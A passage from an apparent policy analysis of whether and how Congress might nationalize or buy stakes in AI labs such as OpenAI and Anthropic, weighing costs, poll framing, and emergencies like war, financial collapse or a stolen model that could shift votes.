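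None of these polls asked whether the government should pay the owners. A purchase at $2.9 trillion would cost about $8,500 per American, before subtracting the value of the labs the government would then own. A poll that stated this price would probably show much less support than one about receiving half the stock, although people might be more willing to pay if they expected the government to recover the money.

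### Emergencies that might change the votes

A war would make a temporary takeover easier to pass. Three months after Wilson took over the railroads, Congress provided an initial $500 million to run them. In a modern war, Congress could pay rent for data centers or a whole lab without accepting permanent public ownership.

A financial collapse would make the labs cheaper, and Congress has experience with rescues. If OpenAI's failure threatened banks or the power companies that had built plants for its data centers, Congress might approve a loan in exchange for most of its stock. Such a rescue would be easier to defend than a purchase at peak prices because existing shareholders would receive little. But Senator Warren's letter and the bailout ban in the Sanders bill suggest that even Democrats who favor public ownership might resist a rescue.

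A full purchase is most plausible in a security emergency in which the government needs a lab to keep working but does not trust its owners to run it. For example, a hostile country might steal a powerful model and use it to attack American infrastructure, and only one lab might have a model strong enough to help defend against it. Shutting that lab down would not help, and copying its current model might not be enough if the attackers kept improving theirs. Members of Congress who had rejected nationalization could change their minds within days, as some did about the bank bailout in 2008.

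Even then, many would look for something cheaper than buying every share. They could order the lab to put defense work first, or pay to condemn its control shares. Even at the upper estimate of $280 billion, condemning Anthropic's control shares would cost 40% of what Congress approved in 2008, before adjusting for inflation.
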